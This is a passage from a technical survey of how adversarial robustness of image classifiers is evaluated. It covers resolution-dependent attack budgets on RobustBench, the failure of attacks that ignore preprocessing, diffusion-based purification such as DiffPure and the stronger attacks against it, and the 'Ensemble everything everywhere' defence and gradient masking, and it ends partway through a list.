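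The maintainers of RobustBench faced this problem when they added ImageNet, because developers crop and resize its photographs in different ways. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker's options are then "not fully comparable" across models. They treated preprocessing and resolution as design choices, like network architecture, and applied one threshold, 4/255 in ℓ∞, to the preprocessed image. Their reason was that ℓ∞ limits each pixel value separately, however many there are.

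Croce and colleagues found that using different versions of software libraries changed a model's accuracy on clean ImageNet images by up to 0.16 percentage points, or 8 images out of 5,000. They suspected the cause was small differences in how the versions resize images, and they made one version the standard.

### A fixed ℓ2 budget shrinks as pictures grow

If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 budget ε₂ evenly over the d values of a picture, each value changes by

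> ε₂ / √d

A common ℓ2 budget for ImageNet is ε₂ = 2, with values scaled from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If the budget is spread evenly, each value can change by 2/388, or 1.31 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. At 448 by 448 there are 602,112 values, the square root is about 776, and each value can change by 0.66 steps. Doubling the resolution at a fixed ε₂ therefore halves the average change allowed per value, regardless of the network.

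A developer can move up an ℓ2 ranking just by raising the input resolution, without improving the network. Suppose a network takes 224 by 224 pictures, and the developer adds a first step that accepts 448 by 448 pictures and averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels. The test pictures are enlarged by turning every pixel into a block of four identical ones. On clean pictures, the new system gives exactly the same answers as the old network. But the smallest change that shifts a block's average by c is now to change all four pixels by c, which has an ℓ2 length of √(4c²) = 2c instead of c. Every attack therefore needs twice the ℓ2 length, so the new system's robust accuracy at ε₂ = 2 equals the old network's at ε₂ = 1.

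The obvious fix is to scale ε₂ with √d, which keeps the average change per value the same. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) did this in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, starting from ε₂ = 2 at 224 pixels, which gives about 2.6 at 288 and would give 4 at 448. They pointed out that a larger ε₂ also lets the attacker make the largest possible change to more values. With ε₂ = 2 the attacker can push four values from one end of the scale to the other, and with ε₂ = 4 sixteen. Sixteen values are the same share of the larger picture, but the higher count arguably makes the attacker stronger. Singh and colleagues preferred that to a test that gets easier for the model as the picture grows.

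### More values for an ℓ∞ attacker

Under ℓ∞, by contrast, higher resolution can favor the attacker. In the example with 2-by-2 blocks, an attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can still change each block's average by at most ε, so the extra pixels don't help the developer. If the network uses those extra pixels, the attacker can change each of them by the full ε as well, which allows everything that was possible on the small picture and some things that were not.

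An early experiment by Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, is consistent with this. They resized small greyscale images from two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes, to 14, 28 and 56 pixels square and attacked networks trained at each size. Among undefended networks, those trained on 14-pixel images resisted ℓ∞ attacks best, with one exception. Pan and Zufelt suggested that smaller images give the attacker fewer pixels to change, or that the networks overfitted on the larger images.

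Preprocessing complicated the result. When JPEG compression or total variance minimisation was applied before the network, larger images tended to do better at small budgets, probably because these steps remove much of what a small image contains. On the 14-pixel images, total variance minimisation did more damage than the attack at every budget up to 8/255. At 16/255 the largest images lost their advantage.

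The digits and clothes are a hard test for large inputs, since enlarging a 28-pixel digit to 56 pixels adds no detail that could help the network. ImageNet photographs usually have extra detail, which shrinking them to 224 pixels removes. A larger input therefore helps both the network and the attacker, and only measurement can show which it helps more.

### One network at five resolutions

Singh and colleagues made that measurement on ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and the ConvStem is a modified first stage that uses overlapping filters instead of cutting the picture into separate patches. They trained the network adversarially at 4/255, only on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and then ran AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet pictures at other sizes without further training. The table gives the percentage of pictures the network classified correctly.

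| ℓ∞ budget | 192 pixels | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

At RobustBench's budget of 4/255, increasing image resolution from 224 to 256 pixels raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points, or 60 images. Singh and colleagues called this kind of gain surprising because they expected the extra pixel values to strengthen the attack. At 8/255, the same increase in resolution raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and at 320 pixels robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower than at 224.

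Most of the 1.2-point gain comes from better recognition of clean pictures. From 224 to 256 pixels, clean accuracy rose by 1.0 point, while the share of pictures that the network got right until the attack altered them barely changed, from 19.8% to 19.6%. From 224 to 320 pixels, clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but at 8/255 the share lost to the attack rose from 45.5% to 49.3%. The harm from the additional values grows with ε, while the benefit of a sharper picture is the same at every budget.

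This does not hold equally for every network. Singh and colleagues found that the best resolution at 4/255 was 256 or 288 pixels for each of the eight models they tested. Clean and robust accuracy rose by about the same amount for several models, including the Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, where both rose by 2.2 points. But the plain ConvNeXt-T gained 0.8 points of robust accuracy and no clean accuracy, and a large vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolutions) gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy and 0.3 of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy explains little of the robust gain for those two models. The smallest gain in robust accuracy was 0.2 points, not much more than the change in clean accuracy that Croce and colleagues saw between software versions. Picking the best of several resolutions also slightly biases the results towards showing a gain.

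Singh and colleagues found only a marginal improvement when they scaled the ℓ2 attack budget with image size. They used a lighter attack and 1,000 images for this test, so a difference of about a point would be hard to detect. If they had kept ε₂ at 2, the average budget per pixel would have fallen by more than a fifth as resolution rose from 224 to 288 pixels, and the score would almost certainly have looked better.

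### Separate networks for each resolution

Singh and colleagues' network was trained on only one picture size, so their results mix the effect of resolution with that of an unfamiliar input. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, avoided this by training a separate network for every size. They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square, using three collections: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to trace to one of ten generators. They trained four architectures, each in an ordinary version and three defended ones, for a total of 192 networks.

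For each picture, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would fool the network, and recorded how large a change sufficed for 90% of the pictures. They measured size as the mean squared change per value, which adjusts for the number of pixels. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this figure for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures, so an attacker had to change each value less in larger pictures.

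The same measurements show the opposite trend when expressed as total ℓ2 length. The next table converts Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' figures for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the food pictures to that measure.

| Picture size | Average change needed per value (steps out of 255) | Total ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 4.5 | 1.97 |
| 128 × 128 | 3.1 | 2.71 |
| 256 × 256 | 2.4 | 4.12 |
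| 400 × 400 | 1.9 | 5.22 |

A benchmark with a fixed budget of ε₂ = 2 would let the attacker break 90% of the pictures at 64 pixels but not at any larger size, and it would rank the 400-pixel network as the most robust of the four. A benchmark that fixed the average change per value at 2 steps would rank that network as the least robust, because the attacker would break 90% of the pictures only at 400 pixels. If the budget is meant to keep the change inconspicuous, the average change per value is the better guide, since a total length of 2 is visible in a small picture but barely noticeable in a large one.

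Singh and colleagues found that a moderately larger input helped, which appears to conflict with the results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. This is partly because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues counted only pictures that a network had classified correctly before the attack, which removes the benefit of higher clean accuracy. When they included that benefit, the networks for larger pictures could do better at very small budgets but fell behind as the budget grew, much as in Singh and colleagues' table.

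Researchers have not settled why larger images are easier to attack. Some theorists have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high-dimensional spaces if each class of images is spread widely enough through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes are packed into tiny regions, and more tightly at higher resolution, so the proofs do not apply to real images. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry combined with the data or the way the networks are built.

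### Attacking the photograph before it is resized

All of these budgets apply to the picture after resizing. Croce and colleagues consider small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes a realistic threat where someone can submit a picture digitally. But a person who uploads a picture to a website controls the file before the website resizes it.

For ℓ∞ this usually makes RobustBench's test stricter than the real situation. Most resizing methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. If the attacker has moved no old pixel by more than 4/255, no average of them can have moved by more than 4/255 either. Anything the attacker can do to the file therefore stays within the budget on the resized picture. The reverse is not true. When a website enlarges a picture, neighbouring pixels come out similar, so no uploaded file could produce an arbitrary pattern of alternating light and dark pixels in the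 result. An attack on the enlarged picture can use that pattern anyway. (Bicubic interpolation is an exception to the argument, because some of its weights are negative and it can overshoot the limit slightly.)

The resolution of the file matters a great deal for ℓ2 budgets. If a website shrinks a 448-pixel photograph to 224 pixels by averaging 2×2 blocks, a change of length 2 in the file has a length of at most 1 when it reaches the network. So a budget of ε₂ = 2 on the file is a much weaker attack than the same budget on the network's input.

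Setting the budget on the original photograph would close the loophole from the example with 2-by-2 blocks, because a developer could not shrink the attacker's budget by enlarging the picture. But the originals differ in size, so an ℓ2 budget would still have to scale with the size of each photograph. The effect on Singh and colleagues' 1.2 points is also hard to predict, because an attacker restricted to the original file would have less freedom against both versions of the network and might lose more of it against one than the other.

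### When the attack ignores the preprocessing

An attack that ignores the preprocessing can also make a model look less robust than it is. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, encountered this problem at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Its Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles from the beam into an absorber. The crystals work only at a precise angle, and a small neural network helps operators find that angle by classifying the signals from two radiation monitors while a crystal turns.

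Preprocessing rescales each monitor's signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds zeros at the front until the signal is 630 points long. The attacker in this study represents sensor noise and beam fluctuations. It may add a disturbance common to both monitors, of up to 10% of each signal's standard deviation, and a separate one of up to 2%.

Fink and colleagues ran PGD with two widely used attack libraries, once through the complete preprocessing and once with each step ignored. They then ran every supposed adversarial example through the real system to check whether it was allowed and still caused an error. These are the results from ART, one of the two libraries, for a network with 93.9% accuracy on clean signals.

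| What the attack took into account | Robust accuracy reported by the library | After checking on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Padding, but not the new mean and standard deviation | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Rescaling, but not the padding | 71.6% | 91.9% |

In both libraries, the reported figure was 9 to 23 points below the checked one whenever the attack left out a step. An attack that left out the padding step could alter the added zeros, which a signal from a monitor cannot do. An attack that did not recalculate the mean and standard deviation made changes that the real system partly cancelled when it rescaled the altered signal.

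The checked figures are also wrong, but they are too high. An attack that searches among impossible changes misses possible ones, which is why 91.9% of signals seemed safe when a proper attack left only 83.8%. Ignoring the padding therefore made the network look 12 points worse before the check and 8 points better after it. A score measured by attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if the attacker could really produce every adversarial example it counts, and the 71.6% figure does not meet that condition.

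The gap grew much larger when Fink and colleagues also replaced their noise model with a plain ℓ∞ budget on the rescaled signal. Robust accuracy was then 9.5% with Foolbox, the other library, compared with 79.4% under the full attack. This comparison changes both the threat model and the preprocessing, so it does not isolate the effect of either. Rescaling a time series also differs from resizing a photograph, so we can infer little about ImageNet from the sizes of these gaps.

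### Which changes are artefacts

When a larger picture raises the score at constant ε₂, any part of the gain that comes from the smaller change per value is an artefact. In the block-averaging example, that is the whole gain. Singh and colleagues' 1.2-point gain at 4/255 is not an artefact, since the attacker had at least as much freedom at 256 pixels as at 224 and still caused slightly fewer errors. It is weak evidence of better resistance to attack, though, because five sixths of it comes from higher accuracy on unattacked pictures. The 2.5-point loss at 8/255 is just as real, and a leaderboard that tests ImageNet models only at 4/255 cannot show it. On this evidence, RobustBench's single threshold is defensible for ℓ∞, but an ImageNet ranking under ℓ2 would need either a fixed resolution or a budget that grows with the size of the picture.

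## Removing perturbations with diffusion models

Diffusion models revived the approach behind PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time, and developers can use the same process to clean up a picture before classifying it. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known defence of this kind, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) and reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Better attacks with the same perturbation budget have since reduced that to about 46%, and researchers still disagree about how to score a defence that uses randomness.

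### Noise first, then denoising

DiffPure processes a picture in three stages:

1. Add random noise in a fixed number of small steps.
2. Run a diffusion model backwards for the same number of steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the picture and removes a little of it. The standard version also adds a small amount of fresh noise each time.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

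The first stage has a simple formula. With x for the picture and ᾱ for the share of the original signal's variance that survives:

> noisy picture = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · random noise

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise for 100 of the 1,000 steps that would turn an image into pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, ᾱ is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0 to 255 scale. This is about five times the attacker's budget of 8/255, so the noise seems large enough to mask the perturbation.

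The added noise doesn't remove the perturbation's effect by itself, because random changes mostly cancel out while adversarial ones add up. In a sum of 3,072 values with weights of equal size, this noise would typically shift the total by only a tenth as much as the perturbation. The defence therefore depends on the denoising network to rebuild the picture without the attacker's pattern. More noise gives the network more freedom to do that, but also erases more of the object.

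### A gradient through a hundred steps

Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing every intermediate result from the forward pass. DiffPure runs a large network 100 times per image, so storing these results takes far more memory than most graphics processors have. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB. The defence also gives a different output on every run, so an attacker has to average gradients over many passes through the purifier (EOT), which adds computation.

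Researchers have dealt with the memory problem in four ways:

- **BPDA** treats the purifier as if it did nothing in the backward pass. This takes little memory but ignores how the denoiser responds to the attacker's changes.
- **The adjoint method** works out the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the denoising path. It is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
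- **A surrogate process** removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker gets an exact gradient for a slightly different purifier.
- **Checkpointing** saves only the picture after each step. On the way back, the computer reruns one step from its saved picture, computes the gradient for that step, throws away the details and moves to the step before. This gives the full gradient at the price of extra computation.

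*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) uses a related method that works through the diffusion process in segments. It also adds a loss on the intermediate images, meant to push the denoising off its normal path.

### From 71% to 46%

The next table shows DiffPure's results across its evaluations. Li, Sun and colleagues compiled most of these figures in *ADBM* (2024) and added their own. All the tests used 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

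| Tested by | Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | BPDA | Purifier ignored | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws averaged per step | Surrogate process | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws averaged per step | Full, by checkpointing | 45.83% |

The second and third rows differ in both the gradient and the attack, and Lee and Kim tested each change separately on a smaller classifier. With PGD, replacing the adjoint gradient with the surrogate cut robust accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. With the surrogate gradient, robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD, although AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack. A likely reason is that AutoAttack adjusts its step size according to whether the loss has risen, and with a random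 defence the loss also rises and falls by chance.

Li and colleagues tested whether a longer attack would lower their figure further. Doubling the draws to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%, both within the variation between runs. Extending this attack therefore doesn't lower the figure, though a different attack still might.

They also found that robustness does not depend on the long denoising chain that made DiffPure so hard to attack. With DDIM, a denoising method that adds no fresh noise, robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. An attacker can easily compute the exact gradient of a single step, so the remaining 41% cannot be due to the attacker running out of memory.

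Weak attacks can also lead developers to adopt changes that reduce robustness. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, uses a similarity measure to guide the cleaned image toward the input. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with guidance from SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. Guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% and barely changed robust accuracy under BPDA, from 75.23% to 74.02%, so it looked like a clear improvement. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, however, guidance cut robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%, apparently because keeping the output close to the input also preserved the perturbation.

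### One draw or the worst of ten

The results above come from testing each finished adversarial image once, with a single random draw of noise. But an attacker whose image fails can often submit it again, and the defence will draw new noise.

Suppose a defended classifier misclassifies an adversarial picture on 20% of draws. If the attacker submits it once, the defence holds with probability 80%. If the attacker submits it ten times and the draws are independent, the defence holds every time with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. On a test set of such pictures, robust accuracy would be 80% on one draw and about 11% on the worst of ten.

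A second defence might always fail on the same 20 pictures out of 100 and never fail on the other 80. It would score 80% both on one draw and on the worst of ten. A single-draw test cannot distinguish the two defences, although the first is almost useless against a persistent attacker.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measured where DiffPure lies between these extremes, using the same budget and testing each of 512 pictures on ten draws. Under the paper's strongest attack, DiffPure was right on 42.54% of draws on average, and 22.66% of pictures survived all ten. If every picture had the same chance of failing on each draw, only about 0.02% would have survived. DiffPure's failures are therefore concentrated on certain pictures, but less completely than in the second defence, because 46.3% of pictures fooled it on some draws and not on others.

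The attack caused only part of the drop. On unaltered pictures, DiffPure was right on 90.98% of draws, but it classified only 76.56% of pictures correctly on all ten draws. The 22.66% should therefore be compared with 76.56%.

The right score depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. A login system may block someone after ten failures, while a spammer can keep trying. For an attacker with one attempt, the right score is the average over many draws, which is more reliable than a single draw per picture. For an attacker with ten attempts, it is the worst result of ten draws, and reporting only the average overestimates robustness to that attacker.

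*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; revised February 2026) proposes purifying several copies of each picture and taking a majority vote. With 11 copies and a 20% error rate per copy, the vote is wrong about 1.2% of the time, and the defence has an 89% chance of surviving ten submissions. However, voting takes 11 times the computation, and it raises the error rate for any picture that fails on more than half of its purified copies.

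### Corrected gradients

Kassis and colleagues also found faults in earlier teams' code for full gradients. In some programs, rounding probably made the backward pass run the denoiser at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Other programs averaged too few draws or left out the gradient that reaches the output through guidance.

The missing guidance gradient mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance. Guidance is a gradient, so the attacker needs a gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not compute by default. Without it, the attacker has almost no information about how the input affects the output. MimicDiffusion's developers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient and measured 2.73% on the worst of 128 draws and 25.78% by majority vote.

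Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with corrected gradients against DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Accuracy on the worst of ten draws was 17.19%, compared with 31.05% under Wang and colleagues' ordinary PGD attack. (Kassis and colleagues give the earlier figure as 36.91%, but in Wang and colleagues' table that number is for GDMP.) With a majority vote over ten copies, DiffPure's accuracy was 39.45%.

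The 17.19% comes from a much harder test than submitting one finished picture ten times. Kassis and colleagues try ten draws after every step of the attack and count a single error at any step as a success for the attacker, so a picture that lasts all 100 steps has survived up to 1,000 draws of slightly different versions. The two teams also report different accuracy on unaltered pictures for the worst of ten draws, 89.06% and 76.56%. With samples of 256 and 512 pictures, sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so their procedures probably differ in other ways too. The majority-vote figure is less sensitive to an occasional unlucky draw.

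The two teams disagree about why DiffPure is hard to attack. Wang and colleagues think that different draws have different weaknesses. If a change in one direction fools half of the draws and the opposite change fools the other half, the average gradient can be close to zero and EOT makes no progress. Their attack therefore gives more weight to draws that seem to share a weakness. Kassis and colleagues reply that an attack with correct gradients changes how the denoiser behaves, so there is no fixed division between weak and strong draws. When they gave both attacks the same corrected gradients and scored them by majority vote, Wang and colleagues' attack left DiffPure at 38.28% and the ordinary attack left it at 39.45%, a difference of 3 pictures. On GDMP the ordinary attack was stronger, leaving it at 16.8%, compared with 25.39% for Wang and colleagues' attack. This suggests that faulty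 gradients caused much of the problem that the weighting was meant to solve.

Kassis and colleagues brought DiffPure's accuracy close to zero, but under a different threat model. They replaced the ℓ∞ budget with a limit on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, and used smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 3.13%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. These changes can exceed 8/255, so the result shows how narrow DiffPure's protection is but does not correct the 39.45% figure.

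### How much of the effect is randomness

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separated the effect of the random noise from that of the denoising. They fixed the noise that the defence would use in the test and let the attacker use it too, which makes the purifier a deterministic function.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under ordinary PGD was 71.9% when the noise was random, and 59.3% when the attack averaged over draws of the noise. When the noise was fixed and known, accuracy under PGD was 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%. Liu and Wei conclude that most of the reported robustness comes from gradient masking due to randomness, and that the rest is real.

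The mechanism is plausible. They computed attacks on the same picture for two different draws of noise and compared their directions, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The average similarity was 0.08. EOT averages over many draws to find a compromise attack, but the defence uses only one draw, and the compromise had a similarity of only 0.17 to the best attack on that draw.

But the 23.7% figure assumes that the attacker knows DiffPure's random numbers, which a developer may reasonably keep secret. The best possible attack without that knowledge would leave accuracy at least as high as the best possible attack with it. The measured gap between the two also depends on how strong the attack on the random version is. It is 48 points with Liu and Wei's ordinary PGD but about 22 with Li and colleagues' result of 45.83%, though their set-ups were not identical. Part of the gap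 that Liu and Wei attribute to randomness therefore came from a weak attack, and part came from the real uncertainty an attacker faces with only one attempt.

Their explanation for the remaining 23.7% differs from the original reasoning behind purification. In their measurements, DiffPure moved attacked pictures further from the clean ones, raising the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. With the noise fixed, however, it moved all the slightly altered versions of a picture to nearly the same place. The average distance of these versions from their common centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24, so a perturbation reached the classifier at about a quarter of its size.

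Robustness was higher when differences shrank more. With 10 noise steps, differences shrank to 55% of their original size and accuracy with known noise was 0.1%. With 50 steps, the figures were 30% and 8.6%, and with 150 steps, they were 20% and 35.3%. Gradient masking would not produce such a regular pattern, and the attacker in these tests faced no randomness. This pattern is therefore the best evidence that denoising itself gives some protection.

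### Image codecs that stay hard to attack

Image compression also tests whether purification can work without randomness. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) passed images through neural codecs before giving them to ImageNet classifiers. A codec compresses an image and reconstructs it with some loss. The codecs they tested are deterministic and differentiable, so an attacker needs neither EOT nor a substitute gradient.

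Some codecs minimise the difference from the original picture, which often makes the result blurry. Others are also designed to make the result look realistic, and fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where encoding has lost the original. Räber and colleagues compared low-realism and high-realism versions of the same or related codecs. The table gives the percentage of pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly under the most effective attack they found for each type of codec.

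| Codec | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (low), HiFiC (high) | 0.98 | 11.83 | 0.02 | 6.65 |
| CRDR | 16.30 | 34.50 | 8.60 | 21.18 |
| MRIC | 26.68 | 39.00 | 12.20 | 21.10 |

With JPEG compression, which Guo and colleagues had used in 2017, accuracy was 5.19% at 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255 once the attack used a smooth approximation of JPEG. Realistic codecs did much better. Räber and colleagues argue that this is because the detail these codecs invent obscures the perturbation and keeps the image similar to the classifier's training images, not because of gradient masking.

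They tried several adaptive attacks, including BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the codec, and an attack designed only to make the codec distort the picture. Accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, to 6.40% for high-realism MRIC at 16/255, as it should when an attack is working. But by default they ran only 10 steps of PGD, compared with 200 in the DiffPure tests, and they tested MRIC only against PGD. Their two most effective attacks were PGD on the true gradient and BPDA with the imitation network. If a substitute gradient is competitive with the true one, the true gradient may not be very useful to the attacker. The results show that realism makes a codec harder to attack with these methods, but they are weaker evidence that a longer attack would also fail.

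### Purification compared with adversarial training

DiffPure provides a real gain on CIFAR-10, since an undefended classifier keeps 0% accuracy at 8/255. The gain is about 40 to 46 points against an attacker with one attempt, and much smaller against one who can retry. Adversarial training achieves much more. Li and colleagues compared their own fast version of DiffPure, which uses five denoising steps, with four adversarially trained networks that had the same architecture as DiffPure's classifier. The trained networks kept 64% to 71% accuracy under AutoAttack, while DiffPure kept 42.2% under Li and colleagues' PGD attack. Their own purifier, ADBM, adapts the diffusion model to attacked pictures and kept 47.7%.

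Combining DiffPure with adversarial training does not help either. Lee and Kim tested an adversarially trained network that had 69.03% robust accuracy under PGD. Putting DiffPure in front of it lowered robust accuracy to 58.24% with 100 noise steps and 52.97% with 200. The purifier replaces the small changes that the network was trained to resist with larger ones.

DiffPure does better than the adversarially trained networks on kinds of perturbation that were not used to train them. Li and colleagues chose networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, those networks had 28% to 32% accuracy, while DiffPure had 60.8%. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. Under an ℓ1 budget of 12, the networks had 8% to 12% accuracy and DiffPure had 44.3%.

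These leads are for an attacker with one attempt. The adversarially trained networks always give the same answer to the same picture, so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker. For DiffPure, Wang and colleagues measured 74.49% on the average draw under a smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but only 41.41% on the worst of ten. Ten attempts could therefore erase most of DiffPure's lead at a budget of 1.

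## The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence under standard and tailored attacks

Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack partly because their gradients take so much computation. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) described an image classifier without this obstacle. It scored about as well under AutoAttack as the best adversarially trained networks, without any adversarial training. Its gradients also looked meaningful to a person, which seemed to rule out gradient masking. Attacks designed for this defence have since removed most of its measured robustness.

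### Noisy copies, many layers and CrossMax

The defence first shrinks a CIFAR picture of 32 by 32 pixels to 16, 8 and 4 pixels square, enlarges these copies to the original size and stacks them with the original, so the network receives twelve colour channels instead of three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels and small changes of contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of one object.

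The defence then takes a prediction from every layer of the network, using a linear classifier that Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained on each layer's output. When they attacked a picture of a dog so that the final layer classified it as a car, most earlier layers still classified it as a dog. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly affected only layers near the target.

Averaging the layers' scores would let a single layer with an extreme score decide the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore combine them with a rule they call CrossMax:

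1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the second or third highest value among the layers. The class with the largest result wins.

The last step borrows from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

In this example, an attacker has fooled only the late layer of a three-layer network. Each cell below gives the original score, then its values after step 1 and step 2.

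| Layer | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 → 0 → 0 | 3 → −1 → 0 | 1 → −3 → −3 |
| Middle | 5 → 0 → 0 | 2 → −3 → −2 | 1 → −4 → −4 |
| Late | 2 → −10 → −10 | 1 → −11 → −10 | 12 → 0 → 0 |
| Average of original scores | 3.7 | 2.0 | **4.7** |
| CrossMax, second highest | **0** | −2 | −3 |

The average gives "car", while CrossMax gives "dog". But the same rule can also give a gradient-based attack misleading gradients. The car's result of −3 comes from the early layer. If the attacker slightly raises the middle layer's score for "car", that layer stays in third place and the result does not change. Raising the late layer's score further does not change the result either, because step 1 subtracts the increase. The gradient of the car's result therefore passes through only one of the three layers, and it switches to another layer whenever the order changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan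 saw this as an advantage, a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker".

### The evidence for the defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used AutoAttack's version for random defences, which runs the two APGD attacks and averages gradients over random draws (EOT). At a perturbation size of 8/255, their best model without adversarial training combined three separately trained networks. It scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10, where the leading RobustBench entry had 73.71%, and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, where the leader had 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the scores to 78.13% and 51.28%. They ran this attack only at the end and did not tune the model against it, so the result looked like a fair test by the field's standard.

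The CIFAR-10 scores come from 128 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so neither score differs clearly from the leader's. The CIFAR-100 result uses 512 images, but its 48.16% is the accuracy when the finished adversarial images are fed back into the network. The same results table gives 37.32% after the two attacks, below the leader's 42.67%. Accuracy is probably higher when the images are fed back in because some that fooled the model during the attack no longer did once it drew new noise.

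The gradients were perhaps more persuasive than the scores. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a plain grey picture and changed it over 400 steps to make the network more confident of a chosen class. This gives noise on an ordinary network, but on theirs it produced recognisable apples, girls and other objects. When they started from a photograph and allowed changes of up to 128/255, the attack divided a pear into two apples and turned a white cloud into a snowy mountain. Masked gradients should not point anywhere useful, but these clearly contained information about the classes. Researchers had also seen such pictures before, in networks that really were robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

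They also checked for gradient masking by replacing step 3 of CrossMax with an average. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They would have expected a much larger fall if CrossMax had been masking gradients. However, the check kept the subtraction in step 2. It was also imprecise. When the last step is an average, the subtraction in step 1 cannot affect the answer, because it lowers all of a layer's scores equally. Yet the model scored 48.44% with only that subtraction and 40.62% with no subtraction, a difference of almost 8 points between classifiers that should have been equivalent.

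### Testing the attack before trusting the score

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) used two diagnostics to check whether the standard attack was working. One was a plot of the loss surface. The tester changes a picture by small amounts in two chosen directions and plots the loss at each point as a height. On a smooth surface, the gradient at one point is a good guide to the loss nearby, but on a jagged one it reflects only the nearest bump, so an attack that follows it wanders or gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues found a very uneven surface and attributed it to both the random noise and CrossMax.

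Such a plot shows only two directions out of 3,072, so it can reveal a problem but cannot show how much it matters. The other diagnostic gives a number. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a unit test for attacks, named after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. It plants adversarial examples and counts how often the attack finds one:

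1. Take a test picture and make random altered copies of it, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the defended network as it is, except for its final layer.
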